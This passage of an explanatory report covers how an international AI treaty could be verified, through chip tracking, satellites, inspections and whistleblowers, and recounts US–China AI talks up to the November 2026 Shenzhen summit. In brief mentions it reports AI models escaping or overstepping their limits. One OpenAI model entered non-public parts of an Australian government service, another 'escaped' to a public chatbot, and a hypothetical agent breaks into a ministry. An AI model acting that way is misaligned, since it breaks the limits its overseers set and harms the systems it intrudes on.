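| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 9½ months | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive |

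Scher and colleagues assume that cheats would use a less precise number format and get about 10¹⁵ operations a second from each chip, so they estimate that 16 chips would need two years rather than five. At that rate, a thousand chips would need 12 days.

The size above which owners must declare a cluster greatly affects how quickly a developer could secretly break the training limit. If a treaty covered only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, a developer could legally leave a cluster of 1,000 undeclared and use it to break the limit in a month. Under MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, an undeclared cluster would need years. But governments would then have to find sites far too small to recognize by satellite.

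Small clusters could also work together. If 63 clusters of 16 chips cooperated perfectly, they would have 1,008 chips and could finish in a month. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same task, wherever they are. Today, slow connections between sites would waste some of the chips' capacity, but methods for training across several sites are improving. If governments cut the training limit tenfold to keep up with better algorithms, all the times in the table would also fall tenfold.

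### Finding the chips

Existing sales and shipping records show who bought chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find owners for many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. About a thousand of those could break MIRI's limit in a month.

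Records are least reliable when a buyer wants to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of document checks as low because people can forge papers and conceal who owns a company. Tracking would work better for new chips. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a declared site, a country could not replenish a hidden stock, whose chips would typically be useful for only a few years.

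Declarations would give inspectors a list to check against. Under MIRI's draft, each country would register its clusters, with serial numbers where possible, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. If a government left a large cluster off the list and inspectors found it, they would have proof of a violation without having to work out what the chips had been doing. No international register of this kind exists. The closest thing is an American program under which some approved data centers keep inventory logs and report to the US government twice a year.

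A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away. Nobody has to enter the building, but the method doesn't work while the chip is in a crate. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

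Satellites can detect a site with 10,000 H100s without the host country's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. Such a site fits into about 2,000 square meters, and cooling equipment is distinctive at that size because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

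Electricity records show which customers use a lot of power around the clock, as AI data centers do. Aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, so the records can only suggest where to look. Scher and colleagues imagine inspectors visiting every smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data center. Power companies already have the data, but a foreign government would usually need their cooperation to see it. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips.

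All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government tried to hide one, nobody could rule out a secret data center of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, enough to break MIRI's limit in three days or less. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become unworkable before the other parts of verification do.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras. As a precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but too expensive to use everywhere.

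Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit a site. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and check the identity of the people showing them around.

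Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. Chips answering ChatGPT users' questions can look just like chips training its successor. One way to separate the two is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model, while a group only answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, but better methods of distributed training would make it less reliable.

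Inspectors could also use devices attached to the network to record the data passing between chips, then compare it with the work the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world. Such monitoring would produce evidence about declared sites but would not help find undeclared ones.

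A third approach is to repeat some of the work. The owner keeps a log of its computing work, and inspectors re-run some of the entries on computers that both sides trust. They don't need to repeat much. If 1% of the entries in a very long log are false and inspectors re-run 300 at random, the chance that they miss every false entry is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The owner could also leave a training run out of the log, so inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

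The estimate would have to be very accurate. In a data center with 100,000 chips, the 1,000 that could break MIRI's limit in a month are 1% of the total, and an error of 2% could hide them. Baker and colleagues aim to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months, which is easier. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use 120,000 chip-days, four times as many as it takes to reach MIRI's limit. Their findings are therefore more encouraging for a looser treaty than for MIRI's.

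The chips themselves could provide the most detailed evidence. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced related security features. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions, and the attacker here might be a government that has the chip.

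### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Secret data centers need engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Interviews could expose contradictions between their accounts, and a whistleblower could reveal almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and almost ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A project with 100 chips would need few people, so as projects get smaller, human sources become less useful at about the same point as satellites do.

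Protecting whistleblowers would be difficult in both countries. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a military project would risk much worse than losing a job, and an American could face prosecution for revealing classified work. Baker and colleagues favor confidential reports limited to possible violations. MIRI's draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers while the researcher's own government watched. That might prevent mistreatment, but it would do little to encourage researchers to speak freely.

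Interviews matter most for MIRI's proposed ban on research, because testing a new algorithm may take only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that checks on declared chips could keep a forbidden algorithm out of the largest data centers but not out of small secret ones. Scher called the checks on research one of the plan's weak points.

Intelligence agencies already watch other countries' AI industries and would continue to under a treaty. They can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other side's consent. But a government that learned about a hidden site this way might not want to reveal how, and other countries might then doubt the accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this with challenge inspections, in which one country's suspicion leads to an international visit, and MIRI's draft borrows the idea.

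### How soon the methods could be ready

Estimates of the lead time vary with the method:

| Method | When it could be ready | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Locating chips by the delay in their replies | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work, with large-scale use uncertain | Harack and colleagues |
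| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about verifying a treaty that governments need very soon, because they would use human inspectors where the technology is missing. With enough access, inspectors can do much of what a future device would do automatically.

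Inspectors can also confirm that a chip is switched off. MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, so a treaty that took effect before monitoring was good enough could interrupt ChatGPT, even though the draft allows people to keep using it. Much of the remaining research is about letting chips run safely under a treaty, and governments that were frightened enough could start one before that research is finished.

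The studies agree on a good deal but are not fully independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both helped to write the Oxford report. None of the studies cites a system that has withstood a determined government, because nobody has built one. Security features inside chips were estimated to take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate, in late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant progress since it was made.

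A shortage of staff could also limit checks. The American agency that enforces chip export rules has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They suggest having accredited private auditors do some of the checks, but Chinese officials might not accept auditors accredited by the US government.

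Some of the San Francisco protesters feared military robots, and limits on these would be harder still to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work, because the weapons move around and armies keep their workings secret.

### Lessons from missiles and biological weapons

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how much intrusion two hostile governments can accept. For 13 years, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but they could not roam the factory. The treaty worked well for years, but after the inspections ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, and it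 withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defense secrets. American officials could make the same objections to inspecting data centers.

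AI chips, like the equipment used in biology, can have both permitted and banned uses. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a chip can run an old model or train a new one. A banned missile is a violation wherever inspectors find it, but with a fermenter or a chip they have to establish what it is being used for, which usually means seeing more of what its owner wants to keep private.

AI also differs from the weapons in most arms control treaties because private companies own most of it, and they have a great deal of money at stake. Scher contrasts Nvidia's market value, about $4 trillion when he spoke, with the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in 1987. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation but have no such way to detect a chip.

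Scher thinks countries would have less reason to cheat on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one, because a secret nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its owner too. This would deter a country only if it believed the danger was real.

Governments can also leave out of a treaty what they can't yet check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise begin with the largest clusters and add smaller ones as inspection improved. Under MIRI's schedule, registration would cover clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but not clusters of 16 until the second year. However, a government could use the delay to hide chips.

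### The secrets each side would give up

A government that proves it is keeping the treaty also reveals things its rival would like to know. A list of its data centers could serve as a list of targets in a war. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so this may be tolerable. Companies would worry more about their training code and model weights, since anyone who stole these could use them immediately. Armies and spy agencies also have large computers that they would not want foreigners to visit. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which might make the treaty easier to sign but would weaken inspection where governments have the most to hide.

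Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a company's work, such as a training run, without showing it to the other country. As a data center runs, it produces a digital fingerprint of each piece of data, a short code that does not reveal the contents. The company later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both governments have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

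Both governments would have to trust the equipment used to check compliance. China might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way in for American spies, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Monitoring devices can be much simpler than AI chips, so the two countries could make them together in older factories that both could inspect.

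Both governments could also make inspections less sensitive before they reach any agreement. Harack and colleagues advise them not to put AI data centers on the same sites as secret military equipment, so that a foreign inspector could later visit a data center without seeing the equipment.

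## US–China talks on AI before the Shenzhen meeting

The US and China would have to negotiate a treaty before either could inspect the other's data centers, and by mid-November 2026 they had barely started talking. They had agreed three times to hold talks on AI and had made one substantive promise, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to limit how capable an AI either country could build.

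### From California to New York

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the session went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

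Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a harsher account. He writes that the Americans outlined the greatest shared risks and the Chinese complained about US export controls on AI chips. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral. The Biden administration never held a second session.

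In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a statement rather than a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance. Both probably gave up little, since few generals want a machine to make that decision. But the agreement showed that the two governments could rule out a use of AI together, six months after a failed meeting.

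Donald Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it.

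Chips were a prominent subject at this summit too. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai say that export controls drew close attention beforehand, and that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, prompted speculation when he boarded Trump's plane during a refueling stop in Alaska.

In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. The talks took place in New York on 20 September as part of a larger trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten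 national security.

| Date and place | What they agreed | What they only discussed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | To hold government talks on AI | The risks of advanced AI |
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing | Shared risks; US chip controls |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses of AI |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Guardrails for the most powerful models |
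| 20 September 2026, New York | Nothing announced on AI | An alert system for AI incidents |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | How to guard against misuse of AI |

### The September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the final evening, the White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The *Fact Sheet* establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. It also includes commitments to hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and to set up a communication channel for incidents.

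China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in that the Chinese one calls the technology AI throughout. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) likewise refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November.

In September, the two presidents agreed only to exchange views. The agreement does not oblige either government to change what it is doing, though the presidents could later use the dialogue to negotiate limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

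The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone," but it is unclear what would count as an incident or what one side would tell the other. Two of OpenAI's accidents show how much this matters. In June, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The other accident was the September escape to a public chatbot, on the day of the New York talks. Neither did obvious damage to the United States or China, so Washington might not have had to report either one under the American proposal, which covered only threats to national security, even though a loss of control could begin with this kind of event.

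Neither announcement named a leader for the dialogue. Bessent and He are the most likely to lead it, because they led the September talks and Bessent has since spoken for the American side. Both are economic officials who also negotiate tariffs. This gives them direct access to their presidents, but it also makes it easy for either country to trade a concession on AI for one on soybeans or chips.

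### What "super intelligence" means to each side

According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump had been pushing for the change because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the old term, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

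China's government continued to write about AI. In November, Bessent said he would discuss AI in Shenzhen. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), putting "super intelligence" in quotation marks as an American expression.

The new name, Super Intelligence Dialogue, makes the talks look much closer to the protesters' demand than they are. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots, while the protesters mean only a kind of system that nobody is known to have built. The two governments could hold the talks without ever discussing such a system.

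This ambiguity could also cause trouble in a negotiation. An American official who read the protesters' slogan in the administration's sense would think they wanted to ban all AI, including ChatGPT. Treaty drafters would need a term that meant the same thing in English and Chinese, and the executive order has made the obvious English term ambiguous.

### Whether the dialogue had met by 14 November

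The dialogue had almost certainly not met under its new name when protesters gathered at OpenAI. Four days earlier, Bessent had discussed it at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that he described the two countries as still setting it up. None of the accounts of his speech mentions a session since September.

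On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next exchange was still due and that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The word "next" implies an earlier exchange, presumably the New York talks.

IANS thought the November exchange would probably be the Trump–Xi meeting. If so, the governments could keep their promise by having the two presidents, who also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss, talk about AI for a few minutes. A treaty like MIRI's, by contrast, would need a standing group of specialists working on it full time.

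Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reports that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Discussing both would help prepare for a treaty, since governments would need to agree on how to identify dangerous models before banning them. It would be just as useful if the two countries kept racing but wanted fewer accidents.

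### How each government described the danger

Trump's statements gave the protesters little reason for hope. In September he dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. The Straits Times reports that at the White House summit he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A treaty that stopped both countries short of superintelligence would at best keep the American lead from growing, and could end it.

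Bessent takes the risks more seriously, but he ranks them below losing to China. In May he said that two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI, deserved the presidents' attention. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November he was talking about "shared risks", though he also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

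In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also says he doubts there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He says the United States will write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". China would have little reason to sign a treaty on those terms.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set the clearest limit on the talks. Just after the September summit, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. An agreement between only two countries might in theory avoid this objection, but MIRI's draft would not, because it would let foreign inspectors into American data centers.

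China's government sounds much more favorable to rules. In May, Guo said that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He put development first, and "governance" can mean anything from technical standards to a ban, so this was not a call for a pause. At the September summit, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". His proposal covers harm done by people using AI, but not the protesters' main fear, which is losing control of it.

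In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

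The essay is the best evidence that the fear of losing control of AI has reached the Chinese establishment, because Qiushi would not normally print something the leadership found objectionable. But the essay does not commit the government to anything. It also suits Beijing's diplomacy, because a global danger supports China's case for global governance, in which it wants a larger role. Chinese officials may still believe the warning.

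Both governments have also suspected that AI safety warnings are meant to help the other country. While Trump was calling fear of existential risk a plot to help China, Chinese leaders and state-backed media were accusing Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. At least one side must have misjudged who would gain from a slowdown. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the rhetoric had cooled by the summit. Still, any politician in either country who proposes a treaty can expect critics to say that it helps the other.

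### Whether Beijing would negotiate in good faith

McGuire argued before the May summit that Beijing mainly worries about falling further behind the United States, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He also thinks any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify.

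He therefore wants talks that cover only safety, combined with "maximum pressure" from tighter export controls. He estimates that closing loopholes in those controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China, afraid of what American models could do to it, would then welcome a deal that put even modest limits on them.

The record supports part of this. The Geneva session went as he describes, and the chip controls were prominent again in May. China has also cut off communication when relations soured. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from the US defense secretary, which is a bad precedent for a channel meant for emergencies. But neither Biden nor Trump is known to have offered Beijing a binding limit on AI that would also have applied to the United States, so there is no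 known offer of that kind for China to have rejected, in good faith or bad. In September, the US government refused limits more openly than any other government.

McGuire accuses Beijing of caring more about the race than about the shared danger, but the same charge applies to Bessent's ranking of the risks. McGuire's claim about verification is also too strong, since even the cautious Oxford report predicted that some rules would be verifiable within five years.

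McGuire's strategy also assumes that the United States would accept limits once it was 18 or 24 months ahead, but Trump said he refused new guardrails to protect a much smaller lead. A larger lead could make Washington less willing to sign an agreement just as China became more willing. It would give the United States time to slow down without fear, but a president would still have to choose to use it that way. The pressure also might not produce a large lead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further curbs to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

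Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, is more hopeful, although he describes himself as a skeptic of broad cooperation with China. In his Townhall article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recounts meetings in China with party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They complained about export controls, limits on remote access to chips and company blacklists, always in that order, and then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. He concludes that American pressure is working, and writes that the Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage".

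Beall wants the United States to race as hard as it can and tighten export controls, but to coordinate with China on a few dangers that cross borders, mainly weaponization and runaway AI. He calls this limit on competition a "competition floor." He asked the presidents for one sentence acknowledging shared risk and one official on each side with the authority to work on it.

By September Trump had obtained most of that. Both governments had acknowledged AI risks in writing, and Bessent and He were in practice the two officials. Beall was therefore right that a small deal was possible, but it is much less clear that leverage produced it. McGuire, who agrees with Beall about export controls, writes that the Chinese government had "long sought such a dialogue". If so, China accepted something it already wanted. The summer's AI accidents and the public alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation may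 have mattered more, by making an alert system easier for Trump to defend.

The deal Beall has in mind is also far from a treaty on superintelligence, because his minimum would still let both countries build more capable systems as fast as they could. If they did, coordination on runaway AI would mostly mean warning each other after something had gone wrong.

He also reports an exchange that supports McGuire's case more than his own. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken over a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire says Chinese military strategists also believe that arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If Xi's advisers agree, they will think that accepting an American proposal for mutual restraint would repeat Moscow's mistake.

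Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's technology policy, stresses instead that the two sides disagree about what the problem is. This disagreement would remain even if both were completely sincere. The diplomatic record supports his view better than McGuire's or Beall's. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss dangerous models, and the Chinese wanted to discuss the chips they could not buy. In September the presidents could not agree on a single name for the technology in their official texts. Bessent talks about testing models before release, while Guo talks about promoting development and improving governance.

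The Qiushi essay suggests that the gap may be narrowing, since its warning about models escaping human constraints is close to what Bessent calls runaway AI. Sharing this fear matters more for a treaty than for an alert system, because a government that did not share it would treat signing the treaty as a concession to bargain over.

Even the incident channel needs some common understanding. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington would call it a malfunction. Beijing would have to decide, probably within hours, whether to believe a government that had just told it to harbor no illusions about their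 differences.

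## What Trump and Xi said and agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November 2026, five days after the protest at OpenAI. They are not known to have discussed a treaty on superintelligence. American officials said the two presidents had agreed that AI needs some minimum safeguards and that humans should take part in military decisions. China's official summaries of the meeting mention neither agreement.

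Trump and Xi covered at least nine subjects besides AI in the hour. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the fuller of two summaries from the state news agency Xinhua, lists trade, farm goods, energy, drugs, illegal migration, online fraud and Taiwan. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) adds Iran's nuclear program and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. An even split would have left about six minutes for AI, including interpretation.

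### What each president said about AI

Xi said China and the US should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks from AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

This was closer to the protesters' fear of losing control than Xi's proposal in September, which covered only the misuse of AI. But he asked only for communication and coordination, which the two governments had already promised each other. He could also have meant that governments should supervise AI companies closely while those companies build more capable systems.

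Trump spoke about AI at the APEC leaders' meeting on the same day. He said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had taken nearly the opposite position on regulation in July, telling a conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards.

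According to the Chinese summary, Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", in that order. This list makes AI look like another area for business between the two countries, whereas Xi raised it as a risk. The English version leaves out Trump's request. The Chinese version calls the technology 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) in Xi's remarks and 超级智能 (super intelligence) in Trump's, so a reader who had not followed the September summit could think the presidents were talking about different things.

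### The "minimum guardrails"

The most promising phrase for the protesters was "minimum guardrails", which Trump used in an interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi had discussed SI, his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and were both very interested in it. Trump said they thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

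BigGo Finance describes this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but the remarks it quotes are weaker, since two people can think something would be good without agreeing to do it. The article also converts its figures into yen, which suggests that it draws on a Japanese report and that Trump's original English may have been slightly different. It also says the presidents agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January, while a Reuters report carried by the Singapore news site AsiaOne two days later describes the truce as still undecided. The article's use of "agreed" is therefore weak evidence that the presidents committed to guardrails.

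Even so, Trump had moved a little since September, when he had been reluctant to add any new guardrails. But a minimum could be very low. The two countries could meet it with a promise to tell each other about serious accidents, or with a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, which both had already made.

It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence as the protesters define it, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI of any kind. After the summit, for example, Bessent spoke of "military decisions that SI makes", although no army is known to have a superintelligence. Neither government has published a definition that would settle the question.

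### Humans in military decisions

Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement on AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

He described the agreement in two different ways. In one version, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation would start without a human being involved. If a general ordered an air campaign and drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the second version, but the first would require a person to take part in choosing each target. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets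 is involved but may not have much control.

The Shenzhen agreement would be much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also less certain, because it rests on the American account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. If both governments intend to keep it, each will have to trust the other to comply, as with the Lima agreement.

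The protesters who chanted against a robot war could count this as modest progress, though it does not address Trazzi's fear. As Bessent described it, the rule requires a person to give the order to attack but does not limit how fast the two countries develop AI. He said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

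### The outcome and the protesters' demand

The treaty the protesters demanded would need a binding text, a means of verification and a start date for negotiations. Their chants also called for an end to the race.

| Part of the demand | Result in Shenzhen | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A binding text | None known; the two sides agreed to write an "action plan" for their relations as a whole | Chinese summaries |
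| A ban on superintelligence | None known; general support for "minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview |
| A halt to the race | No; Bessent wanted American laboratories to stay ahead | Bessent's interview |
| Verification | None announced | – |
| A date for negotiations | None for a treaty; another Trump–Xi meeting expected in December | Ng; AsiaOne |

A start date for talks would have been the easiest of these to grant, since it would not have committed either government to sign anything or to stay in the talks. The presidents apparently did not agree even to that, which suggests they were some way from considering a ban, rather than stuck on its details.

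The action plan comes closest to offering a chance for further agreement on AI. Yang and Wang write that both sides agreed to draw it up to carry out what the presidents had already agreed. If officials include AI, they could use the plan to define what counts as an incident or to name who leads the dialogue that the presidents announced in September. Neither Chinese summary describes what the plan will cover, so officials could also leave AI out.

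Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. EconoTimes reports that the three leaders pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms control agreement. Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years, and world leaders understand what they can do. A summit that produced only a promise to talk about them was unlikely to produce a ban on a technology that nobody has yet built.

Both governments also had reasons to focus on easier subjects than AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who was in Shenzhen for the business meetings, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that early results could build trust. He added that a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses. The title of the White House's fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026),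 suggests that the administration had similar priorities.

The trust Chen describes could in principle lead to a treaty eventually, if the two governments start with soybeans and move on to AI later. But this may take too long, because Trazzi expects dangerous systems soon and trust between the two governments has tended to take a long time to build and to be lost quickly.

### New limits on chips

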